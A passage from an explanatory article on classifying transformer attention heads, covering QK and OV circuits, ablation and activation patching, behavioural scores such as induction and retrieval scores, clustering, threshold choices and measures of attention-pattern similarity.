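# Classifying attention heads by their behaviour and geometry

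## What does an attention head do, and what would a classification describe?

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It moves information from one position in a text to another. Each layer of a transformer has several heads working in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still experiment on, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total. Llama-3.1 70B, the largest of six models that Elhelo and Geva (2024) mapped in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120.

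Training sets each head's weights, so researchers examine the finished model to try to work out what each head does. Some heads behave simply and have names. Previous-token heads, for instance, always read from the token just before the current one. Most heads have no obvious name. A classification would sort all heads into groups, in the hope that knowing a head's group would let researchers predict something else about it.

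### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small). Each layer then computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token.

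A layer consists of attention heads and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, so only the attention heads move information between positions. Without them, the prediction after "sat" could not depend on whether an earlier word was "cat" or "judge".

As originally described, a transformer's attention layer joins its heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one can instead split this matrix into one block per head, multiply each head's result by its block, and add the products to get the same output. Each head therefore has its own output, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Researchers can measure or delete that output for a single head.

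### Where a head reads and what it writes

Stack the residual-stream vectors of a text as the rows of a matrix $X$, with $d$ numbers per row. A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ (query, key, value and output). The first three shrink a vector from $d$ numbers to a much smaller $d_h$, often 64 or 128, and the last expands it again. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the head's attention pattern is

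$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{XW_Q\,(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Row $i$ of $XW_Q$ is the query of token $i$, and row $j$ of $XW_K$ is the key of token $j$. Their dot product scores how strongly position $i$ should read from position $j$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ keeps scores from growing with the width of the head. In models that write text from left to right, a mask discards the scores for later tokens. The softmax then exponentiates each remaining score and divides by the row's total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. If the last of four tokens has scores of 0, 0, 5 and 0, the third token gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5+3)$, about 98%, and the other three share the remaining 2%.

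The head's output at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The head averages the vectors of the tokens it reads from, weighted by the attention pattern, and multiplies the result by $W_V W_O$.

The four matrices act only in two pairs. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$, called the QK circuit, determines where the head reads from. The product $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues describe the choice of source tokens as "completely separable" from what the head moves. They show this with a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, records every attention pattern, and runs it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, each head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, and the QK circuit has no further effect on it.

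The QK and OV circuits are algebraically separate, but training adjusts them together, and every head after the first layer reads vectors that earlier heads have already changed. Certain attention patterns may well tend to go with certain OV circuits in a trained model, although the architecture doesn't require it.

### Two patterns on a four-token sentence

If each word of "The cat sat down" is one token, an idealised previous-token head has the attention pattern below. Each row is a position that reads, and each column is a position it reads from.

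| Previous-token head | The | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **cat** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **sat** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **down** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A first-token head puts its attention on the first token from everywhere:

| First-token head | The | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **cat** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **sat** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
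| **down** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Softmax never gives exact zeros, so a real head would have values like 0.98 and 0.01. The first two rows are the same for both heads, because "The" can read only from itself and the token before "cat" is also the first token. The heads differ only from the third row on.

Now give each head one of three OV circuits: one that copies what it reads, one that reverses its sign, and one that writes nothing. The position of "down" receives the following:

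| | Copy | Reverse | Write nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Previous-token head** | $x_{\text{sat}}$ | $-x_{\text{sat}}$ | 0 |
| **First-token head** | $x_{\text{The}}$ | $-x_{\text{The}}$ | 0 |

All six combinations are possible, although a real OV circuit passes the vector through only $d_h$ numbers and so copies or reverses only part of it. Two heads with identical patterns can therefore have opposite effects. In the last column, neither head has any effect, even though their patterns differ.

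In real models, heads with similar attention patterns can have opposite effects. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small picks the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They found heads that read from the name "Mary" and raise its probability, which they called Name Mover Heads. They also found Negative Name Mover Heads, which read from names in the same way but lower the probability of the name they read. To check this, they passed the vectors of names through each head's OV circuit and counted how often the same name came out among the top five predictions. It did so over 95% of the time for the Name Movers, and 98% of the time for the Negative Name Movers after they flipped the sign of the OV circuit. Sorting these heads by attention pattern alone would have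 put them in the same group.

### Why heads need signatures

"Layer 5, head 3" does not mean the same thing in every model of a given design. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and the order of the terms does not affect the sum. Li and Shen (2026) show in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that reordering a layer's heads leaves its function exactly the same, provided all four matrices of each head move together. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small have 479,001,600 equivalent orderings, and which one a training run arrives at depends on the random numbers it started from.

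Reordering the heads can make nearly identical weights look almost unrelated in a naive comparison. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares the attention weights of three models with those of further-trained versions of the same models. The cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was between 0.999 and 1.000. It fell to between 0.07 and 0.15 after a random shuffle of the heads, which does not change the model's behaviour. (If heads share keys and values in groups, the shuffle has to respect the groups.) The high similarity before the shuffle also suggests that heads keep their numbers when someone trains an existing model further. Head numbers do not correspond between a model and a refit, which is the model trained again from another random seed.

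Even the weights inside a single head are partly arbitrary. Li and Shen show that adjusting $W_K$ can cancel the effect of multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix, and that the same holds for $W_V$ and $W_O$. Only the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ stay fixed, so Li and Shen use them to match heads across models. Position encodings can restrict the choice of matrix.

So comparing heads requires a signature, a measurement that does not depend on how the heads are numbered. It might be the head's attention pattern on a fixed set of texts, its output, its QK and OV products, or how much deleting it harms the model. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) use attention patterns to test whether two teams using the same design and data end up with the same heads. For each head in one model, they compute the cosine similarity between its pattern and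 that of every candidate head in another, average over the prompts, and keep the best match. When they let a head match any layer, most of the best matches came from a similar depth, so the layer number is somewhat informative across training runs even though the head number is not.

Bali and colleagues' measure does not include the OV circuit, so a head that copies and a head that reverses would count as a perfect match if their patterns agreed. On the toy sentence above, the previous-token head and the first-token head have a cosine similarity of 0.5. All of this similarity comes from the first two rows, because "The" can read only from itself, and for "cat" the previous token is also the first.

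### Ablation and patching

Signatures taken from attention patterns or weights describe a head by itself. Researchers interfere with the head to find its causal role, which is its effect on the model's predictions.

Ablation removes a head's output while the rest of the model runs as usual, and researchers commonly score the head by how much the model's prediction error rises. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, since later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset, and they found the results noisy. They used mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over some set of texts. Suppose a head writes (5, 1) on one input and (5, −1) on another. Zero ablation removes the whole vector, while mean ablation substitutes (5, 0) and so removes only the part that differs between the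 inputs. A head that wrote the same vector for every text would therefore look useless under mean ablation but might look vital under zero ablation. The result of mean ablation also depends on which texts are used for the average. Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same grammatical frame but three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar while removing information about which name was repeated.

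Activation patching replaces a head's output with the output it had on a different text. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the head's output on the Louvre prompt, pastes it into a run on the Colosseum prompt, and checks whether the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". If they do, the head carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are in English and ask for a place, so this comparison will not reveal heads that handle the language or the type of answer. Pasting from a corrupted run into a clean one tests whether a head is necessary for the answer, while pasting from clean into corrupted tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, corrupting one changes nothing,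 but restoring either brings the answer back.

### Clustering

Once every head has a numerical signature, an algorithm can group the heads without predefined labels. The most familiar method is k-means. The user picks a number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ centres among the signatures. It assigns each head to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its heads, and repeats until no head changes cluster. This tends to make the squared distances from heads to their centres small, though it can settle on a grouping that doesn't minimise them. It also returns $k$ clusters even when the heads vary continuously, with no separate groups.

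In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) used k-means to cluster attention heads in ESM-3, a model that reads proteins as strings of amino acids. They included the 149 heads, out of 1,152, that consistently mattered when the model filled in a missing piece of a repeated stretch. They described each head by features such as how steadily it reads from a fixed distance away, how strongly it favours particular amino acids, and how much it contributes to the prediction. They chose $k = 3$ because two standard checks supported it. One finds the point where extra clusters stop reducing the distances within clusters by much, and the other measures whether heads sit closer to their own cluster than to the next. One cluster held 99 heads that read from fixed offsets, another held 43 that favour certain amino acids, and the third held 7 induction heads, which here read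 from the matching place in the other copy of the repeat.

Pomerants and colleagues had first looked through the attention patterns by eye and seen three behaviours, and then defined features to capture them. The algorithm found the same three, which is a useful check on what they saw but weaker evidence that the heads would fall into those groups under a different choice of features.

### What membership of a group could mean

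When two heads are in the same group, the most modest conclusion is that their signatures are similar on the texts tested. Some authors claim no more than this. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) name two groups "novelty" and "repetition" heads after what the heads attend to, and warn that the names describe "attention profiles, not established computational functions".

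A stronger claim is that the heads compute the same thing, meaning that each would write the same vector if given the same residual stream. This depends on the OV circuit as well as the attention pattern. Name Movers and their negative counterparts, for example, have similar attention patterns but write in opposite directions.

One can also claim that the model depends on the two heads in the same way, so that removing either would do similar damage. The effect of removing a head depends on what the other heads do, so it is not a property of that head alone. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying names only when the regular Name Movers are removed. Deleting a head that has a capable backup can therefore have little effect, even if the head was doing real work. For this reason, Pinier and colleagues measured the resemblance between heads separately from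 the effect of removing them, and found that the two measures diverge.

How much of this a classification has to describe depends on its purpose. Resemblance between heads may be enough for someone who has 5,120 heads and limited time, and wants a shortlist to study. Comparing models requires more than resemblance. Bali and colleagues worry that an explanation based on one model's heads may not hold for the next training run, and settling that requires knowing whether heads matched across runs do the same computation.

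Pruning, which means deleting heads to make a model smaller and faster, requires only the claim about dependence. As Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, an engineer who prunes a model has to know which heads the model can work without, but not what those heads compute. Ablation tests this directly, but it requires a separate evaluation for every head, and many more to test heads in combination. A signature that predicted the results of ablation and took little compute to measure would avoid most of those evaluations.

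## How are heads labelled by their behaviour on test inputs?

The most common way to label heads is to choose a behaviour in advance and score every head for it. Researchers build inputs that call for the behaviour, run the model, and measure how much of each head's attention goes to the positions that fit the behaviour. They then label every head that scores above some threshold. One run scores every head in the model, but only for behaviours that researchers chose to test.

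### Scores from the attention pattern

Four of the standard scores are averages of entries in the attention pattern, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. On a text of $N$ tokens, the previous-token score and first-token attention are

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}A_{i,i-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_{i,1}$$

The other two need a text that repeats itself. Researchers usually draw $m$ random tokens and show the sequence twice. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so a head can find the match only through the repetition. As *HeadMem* (2026) defines them, the duplicate-token score is the average attention from a token in the second copy to the same token in the first, and the induction score is the average attention to the token just after that one:

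$$\text{duplicate}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{2m}A_{i,\,i-m} \qquad \text{induction}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{2m}A_{i,\,i-m+1}$$

The induction score also goes by the name of prefix-matching score. Suppose that a head has this (invented) pattern on "fig oak sun fig oak sun":

| | fig 1 | oak 1 | sun 1 | fig 2 | oak 2 | sun 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **fig 1** | 1.0 | | | | | |
| **oak 1** | 0.8 | 0.2 | | | | |
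| **sun 1** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | | |
| **fig 2** | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
| **oak 2** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| **sun 2** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The induction score is the mean of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which is 0.60. The duplicate-token score is 0.10, the previous-token score is 0.26 and first-token attention is 0.45. This head attends to the first token until something repeats and then behaves like an induction head, so it scores high on both induction and first-token attention.

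Even for a single behaviour, a head's score depends on the formula used, so a threshold means little unless the exact formula is given. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026), from a Python library for studying transformers, divides the attention on the target positions by all of the head's attention, including attention from the first copy, where there is nothing to match. On these six tokens our head would get 1.8/6, or 0.30, and a perfect induction head would get only 0.50. The library can also discard attention to the first token before dividing, which raises our head's score to 0.55.

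### How the list of named types grew

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues labelled heads in models that translate from English. They estimated which heads contributed most to the output, then based their criteria on those heads' attention patterns. A positional head gives its largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. A syntactic head links words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject, and must beat a baseline that always guesses the most common relative position by at least 10%. In the English–Russian model, the best verb-to-subject head was right 45% of the time, against 35% for the baseline. The best noun-to-adjective head was right 74% of the time, against 72%, so position explained nearly all of its accuracy. They also found one head in the first layer of each model that tended to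 attend to the rarest words in the sentence.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard test for induction heads. On repeated random tokens, a head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Some later work tests only prefix matching. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) does so on the grounds that high copying scores are common among less relevant heads. A head that attends to the right token but lowers its logit would pass this version of the test. Olsson and colleagues proposed induction heads as the main mechanism by which models learn from examples in a prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) instead attributed much of this learning to function-vector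 heads, whose combined outputs encode the task that the examples illustrate.

Wang and colleagues approached labelling from the other end. They started with their "Mary and John" sentence, in which "John" appears twice, and worked backwards from the right answer, "Mary". Their main tool was path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later parts of the model. Only after finding a head that mattered did they examine its attention and name it. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

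| Class | Reads from | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | the first "John", from the token after it | marks that token as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | the first "John", from the second | signals that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | the token after the first "John", from the second "John" | sends the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | the second "John", from the last token | steers Name Movers away from "John" |
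| Name Mover | "Mary", from the last token | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | names, from the last token | lowers the logit of the name it reads |
| Backup Name Mover | varies | takes over if the Name Movers are missing |

These are roles in one task, and some would have no obvious meaning outside it. Wang and colleagues also tested some of the heads on random tokens. The two duplicate-token heads they tested attended strongly to earlier copies of the current token, and two induction heads passed both halves of the standard test. They did not check in the weights that the duplicate-token heads copy positions. They also noted that the induction heads play an unusual role in this circuit, because their output points to the first "John" instead of predicting the next word.

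The seven classes are also not mutually exclusive. According to the post *Some common confusion about induction heads*, two of the Name Movers are in the top 10% of GPT-2 small's heads for both prefix matching and copying. Anyone who ran only the standard test would have labelled them induction heads.

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) defines a type of head by what it writes. Successor heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "2" into "3". To score a head, Gould and colleagues pass a token's embedding through the model's first feed-forward block and then the head's OV circuit, and convert the result to logits. The head succeeds on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. It counts as a successor head if it succeeds on more than half of a set of tokens from eight sequences, including numbers, months and letters. The score doesn't depend on the attention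 pattern, so it shows what the head would write if it read only from "Monday", but not how often it reads from such tokens in ordinary text.

Retrieval heads came from tests of long inputs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence (the "needle") in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that the needle answers. A head gets credit for a needle token when the model generates that token while the head's largest attention weight is on the same token inside the needle. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ gets credit for, then

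$$\text{retrieval score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that gets credit for 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model and called any head above 0.1 a retrieval head. About 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold. They describe these heads as copying and pasting, but the score doesn't measure what a head writes. It also depends only on which token gets the most attention, so a head that gives 40% of its attention to the first token and 39% to the right needle token gets no credit.

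*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that a test for verbatim copying can miss heads that find relevant passages when the model paraphrases or reasons about them. Retrieval heads also overlap with induction heads, an older type. *HeadMem* ran the induction and duplicate-token tests on the 16 heads that its own retrieval test picked out in each model. In the Llama and Mistral models, these heads as a group read from the token after a match, as induction heads do.

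Researchers are still finding new types of heads. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) describes filter heads, which pick out the items in a list that meet a condition. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 7 of the 79 strongest filter heads were also among the 79 strongest function-vector heads.

### The four-stage survey

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, collected several dozen of these types and sorted them into four stages of problem solving:

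| Stage | What the heads contribute | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Recalling | facts and habits learned in training | memory heads |
| In-Context Identification | relevant structure and content in the prompt | previous-token, duplicate-token, retrieval and Name Mover heads |
| Latent Reasoning | conclusions from what the earlier stages gathered | induction, successor and S-Inhibition heads |
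| Expression Preparation | a form suitable for output | amplification heads, which strengthen the right option in multiple-choice questions |

Zheng and colleagues based the stages on models of human thought from cognitive science, such as ACT-R, which divides cognition into modules for perception, memory and action. They matched published descriptions of heads to the stages by analogy. They did not measure all the types on one model with one set of tests. The scheme is a convenient index to the literature, but it gives no independent evidence that heads fall into four groups.

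Zheng and colleagues' categories do not always match the heads found in the original studies. Their account of Wang and colleagues' "Mary and John" task starts with subject and relation heads, which recall that the answer should be a name, and ends with an amplification head that boosts "Mary". None of these is among the seven classes that Wang and colleagues found. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their categories may overlap, that models can return to an early stage in a late layer, and that researchers have looked for many of the types in only a few models.

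### Statistics that need no target behaviour

Some measurements describe a head without any guess about what it does. The simplest is attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(-\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\log A_{ij}\Big)$$

A head's attention entropy is zero when every position attends to a single token. Its maximum at position $i$ is $\log i$, so entropies from texts of different lengths are hard to compare. Entropy also doesn't measure where the attention goes, so an ideal previous-token head and an ideal first-token head both score zero.

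A similar measure is the average of the largest attention weight at each position, which Voita and colleagues call a head's confidence (they exclude attention to the end-of-sentence token). Our invented head has a confidence of 0.70, which mixes its attention to the first token with its response to repeats. A head with low confidence can still be important. The rare-word head in Voita and colleagues' English–Russian model had low confidence, but they estimated that it contributed more to the translation than any other head in its layer.

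Output norm measures the average length of the vector that a head produces. It can expose a head that has a busy attention pattern but reads near-zero vectors and so writes almost nothing. It doesn't measure direction, so a head that copies and a head that reverses can have equal norms. Norms also need to be judged relative to other heads in the same layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, found that a value-vector norm of 1.0 could be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last. They therefore also divided each head's score by its layer's average. They measured the norm before applying the matrix $W_O$, which can stretch or shrink the vector before it reaches the residual stream.

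The participation ratio estimates how many directions a head's output varies over. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, records a head's output at one position for many inputs, stacks these vectors into a matrix and computes its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how much of the output lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

$$PR=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

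A head that always writes along one direction has a ratio of 1, and a head whose output is spread evenly over 20 directions has a ratio of 20. Many authors use the same name for $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which agrees in these two cases but usually gives a somewhat smaller number. Xu trained a small model to look up a codeword mentioned earlier in the text. In one training run, the ratio for four heads rose from about 2 to over 20 as the model learned the task. It rose because the heads had started to read from the codeword, which had 512 possible values.

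Dividing by the total removes the size of the output, so a head that writes tiny vectors in many directions gets a high ratio. A head that has learned nothing can also get one. In Pythia, a family of open research models, first-layer heads start training with a ratio of about 60 because their attention is still random. Xu addresses this by summing the ratio over the course of training, but in models of about a billion parameters, the resulting ranking still places general-purpose heads from the first two layers above the induction heads.

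These statistics are not interchangeable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues applied 12 inactivity scores to Llama-3.1-8B, including first-token attention, entropy and output norm, and set each threshold to flag about 10% of heads. For the two scores that agreed most, only 58% of the heads flagged by either were flagged by both. Ablation is needed to determine which of these scores finds heads that a model can do without.

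### What the threshold decides

Papers that use the same score can label different heads because they set different thresholds. For retrieval heads, Wu and colleagues use a threshold of 0.1, as does *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), while *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) uses 0.5. With a 10-token needle, these thresholds correspond to one token and five tokens. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) lets the user choose the threshold.

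Xu uses a relative threshold. Xu defines a head's selectivity for a label as its attention on the target positions divided by the attention one position would get if attention were spread uniformly. Each head gets whichever of six labels has the highest selectivity, provided it is at least 30. In a 256-token text with one target, a selectivity of 30 is about 12% of the head's attention. Under the published formula, selectivity on such a text cannot exceed 255, but Xu reports 27,776 for a previous-token head. In practice, Xu probably divided by the attention the head gave to other positions, which can be close to zero.

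From these labels, Xu concludes that 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work, across an eightfold range of model sizes. The percentages are similar mostly because of the cutoff Xu used. Xu ranked the heads by participation ratio over training, took the top 30 of 144 in two models and the top 80 of 384 in a third, and counted how many of these earned a label. Both cutoffs select 20.8% of the heads, so the result could not exceed 20.8% in any model. When the same labelling threshold of 30 is applied to every head in the largest of the three models, at least 70% count as first-token heads. Xu also counted heads whose induction selectivity beat nearly all random targets. These made up about 18% of heads in two Pythia models, but between 4.7% and 27.3% in three larger models. Xu therefore limits the claim to models of similar size in the same family.

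A head's label can also depend on where in the text one measures it. Xu repeated the labelling at five positions. About a fifth of previous-token heads lost that label at one or more positions, as did about a fifth of the heads that attend to their own position.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also requires a margin. After each score is divided by its threshold, a head's top score has to pass its threshold and beat the runner-up by a factor of 1.5, which leaves mixed heads unlabelled. The paper's "induction score" measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which most authors would call a duplicate-token score, and measures it only from the position where the model makes its prediction. On the last row of the table above, our invented head gives 0.1 each to the previous token, the first token and the earlier "sun". These scores are below their thresholds of 0.20, 0.30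 and 0.15, so the head would get no label despite having a standard induction score of 0.60.

### Membership-testing heads, and a control that changed a label

Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, argues that some heads in GPT-2 small act like Bloom filters, testing whether the current token has already appeared. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. It never misses an item in the set, but it sometimes reports one that isn't, and these false positives become more common as the filter fills up. With $n$ items, $m$ bits and $k$ hash functions (rules that assign each item to bits), the false-positive rate is about $(1-e^{-kn/m})^k$.

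Balogh wrote 100 sentences in which a word occurs twice ("the doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine"), with matching versions that replace the second occurrence with a synonym or an unrelated word. A head qualified if its attention from a repeated word to the first occurrence averaged at least 0.05 and was more than three times its attention from a new word to a random earlier token. It also had to miss fewer than 10% of repeats. Four heads qualified, with attention ratios from 51 to 146. The next head had a ratio of 2.7, so a threshold of 50 would have selected the same four heads.

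The membership testers look a lot like duplicate-token heads, and Balogh agrees that they are mostly the same heads. Three of the four rank first, second and fourth on a duplicate-token test. Balogh distinguishes them by how generally they respond. Other high-scoring duplicate-token heads react less to repeated words that aren't names, averaging 0.49 on an index of generality, compared with 0.70 for the membership testers. This is a difference of degree within a known type. The stronger claim is that the heads fill up as Bloom filters do.

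In the first version of that experiment, Balogh increased the number of distinct tokens and let the text grow longer at the same time. L3H0 (layer 3, head 0) followed the Bloom filter formula almost perfectly. Balogh then fixed the length at 200 tokens and varied only the number of distinct ones, counting a false positive whenever a new token gave more than 0.1 of its attention to the earlier tokens. The curve for L3H0 disappeared:

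| Distinct tokens | L1H11 | L0H1 | L0H5 | L3H0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 20 | 97.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 180 | 100% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% |

Balogh relabelled L3H0 as a "prefix-attention head", which reads from everything earlier in the text. The control shows that its original curve came from text length, but the new label is doubtful. In the sentence test, L3H0 gave 0.277 of its attention to a repeated word's first occurrence, against a baseline of 0.005. A head that read from all earlier tokens alike would not show this gap. The comparison heads in the control also had false-positive rates of 100%, and two of them, L5H5 and L6H9, are induction heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. L3H0 may be a head that attends to a specific match when there is one and to some default token otherwise, and such a head would fail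 this test too. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) still lists L3H0 as one of the circuit's duplicate-token heads, while Balogh's duplicate-token test ranks it 50th out of 144.

The Bloom filter comparison is weak for the other three heads as well. L0H1 and L0H5 have false-positive rates of 4.0% and 0.7% at 180 tokens, whereas a 64-bit filter, the natural size for heads that work with 64 numbers, would fill up and have a rate above 94%. Only L1H11 follows the Bloom filter formula, but Balogh fitted two free parameters to five measurements of it, three of which were 100%, so a near-perfect fit was almost guaranteed. Ablation also gave no sign of a dedicated repeat detector. Replacing the four original candidates with their average outputs raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, less on sentences with repeats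 (9.3%) than on sentences without them (13.0%). The heads do respond to repeated tokens, but the existing label "duplicate-token head" already describes that behaviour.

### Scoring every head in newer models

Several groups have now run such tests on whole models, and most heads in these models remain unlabelled unless first-token heads count as a type. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* reports prefix-matching scores of 0.3 or more for about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, with the highest at 0.98. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists ten previous-token heads, nine induction heads and five duplicate-token heads among the 336 heads in Qwen2-0.5B. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) scores heads for eight functions involved in reasoning, and fewer than 7% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B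 exceed its very low importance threshold of 0.001.

*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) labels all 192 heads of a model whose heads share one compressed set of keys and values in each layer. It scores each head for previous-token attention, induction, first-token attention and attention within a five-token window. All five induction heads it found are in layer 12, and the paper suggests that the shared compression forces them into the same layer. However, the test texts were 50 children's stories cut to 64 tokens, which contain far fewer repeats than a random sequence shown twice, so the test could easily have missed weaker induction heads in other layers.

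In *HeadVis*, a tool from Anthropic for browsing heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compute scores for heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. They also publish results for every head of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. Their induction score, computed on ordinary text, measures attention from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. They found that the score works well for heads in early layers but misses many in the middle of the model, which don't need an exact token match. One such head helps with rhyming verse. At "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream" and promotes another line break. Its OV circuit copies as an ordinary induction head's does, but the head matches words by sound, so this attention doesn't count towards a score that requires identical tokens.

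## Can heads be grouped by the shape of their attention patterns?

Researchers can group heads with similar attention patterns instead of scoring them for behaviours chosen in advance. The groups can differ greatly depending on how similarity is measured.

### Comparing two patterns

Two heads that process the same text produce attention patterns of the same size, so researchers can compare them entry by entry. The most common measure is cosine similarity, which Bali and colleagues used to match heads across training runs. It treats each matrix as one long list of numbers:

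$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}^2}}$$

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) averages the result over 256 sentences. Because the formula squares the weights, rows with concentrated attention dominate the result. A row that puts all its attention on one token adds 1 to the sum of squares, while a row that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens adds 0.01.

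The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares patterns row by row instead. For two rows $p$ and $q$ with midpoint $m=(p+q)/2$,

$$JS(p,q)=\frac12\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{m_j}+\frac12\sum_j q_j\log\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

This is 0 for identical rows and $\log 2$, about 0.69, for rows that have no tokens in common. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) averages it over words to find each head's closest counterpart in another model. A simpler option is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two rows. *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) used a similarity score based on this distance and found that the best-matched heads in successive layers of a 24-layer model reached about 0.8 out of 1.

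All of these measures require running both heads on the same text. An induction head's pattern depends on where the text repeats, so the same head can produce quite different patterns on two texts. Researchers can get around this by reducing each pattern to a short list of numbers and comparing the lists. They can choose the numbers by hand, such as the share of attention that goes to nearby tokens, or train a neural network to produce them.

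### The first-token problem

Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, and this can swamp every other difference between them. Suppose that two heads have the rows (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.9}{0.9^2+0.1^2}=\frac{0.81}{0.82}\approx0.99$$

If we drop the first token and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, the rows become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0. The Jensen-Shannon divergence rises from 0.07, meaning the rows were nearly identical, to its maximum of 0.69.

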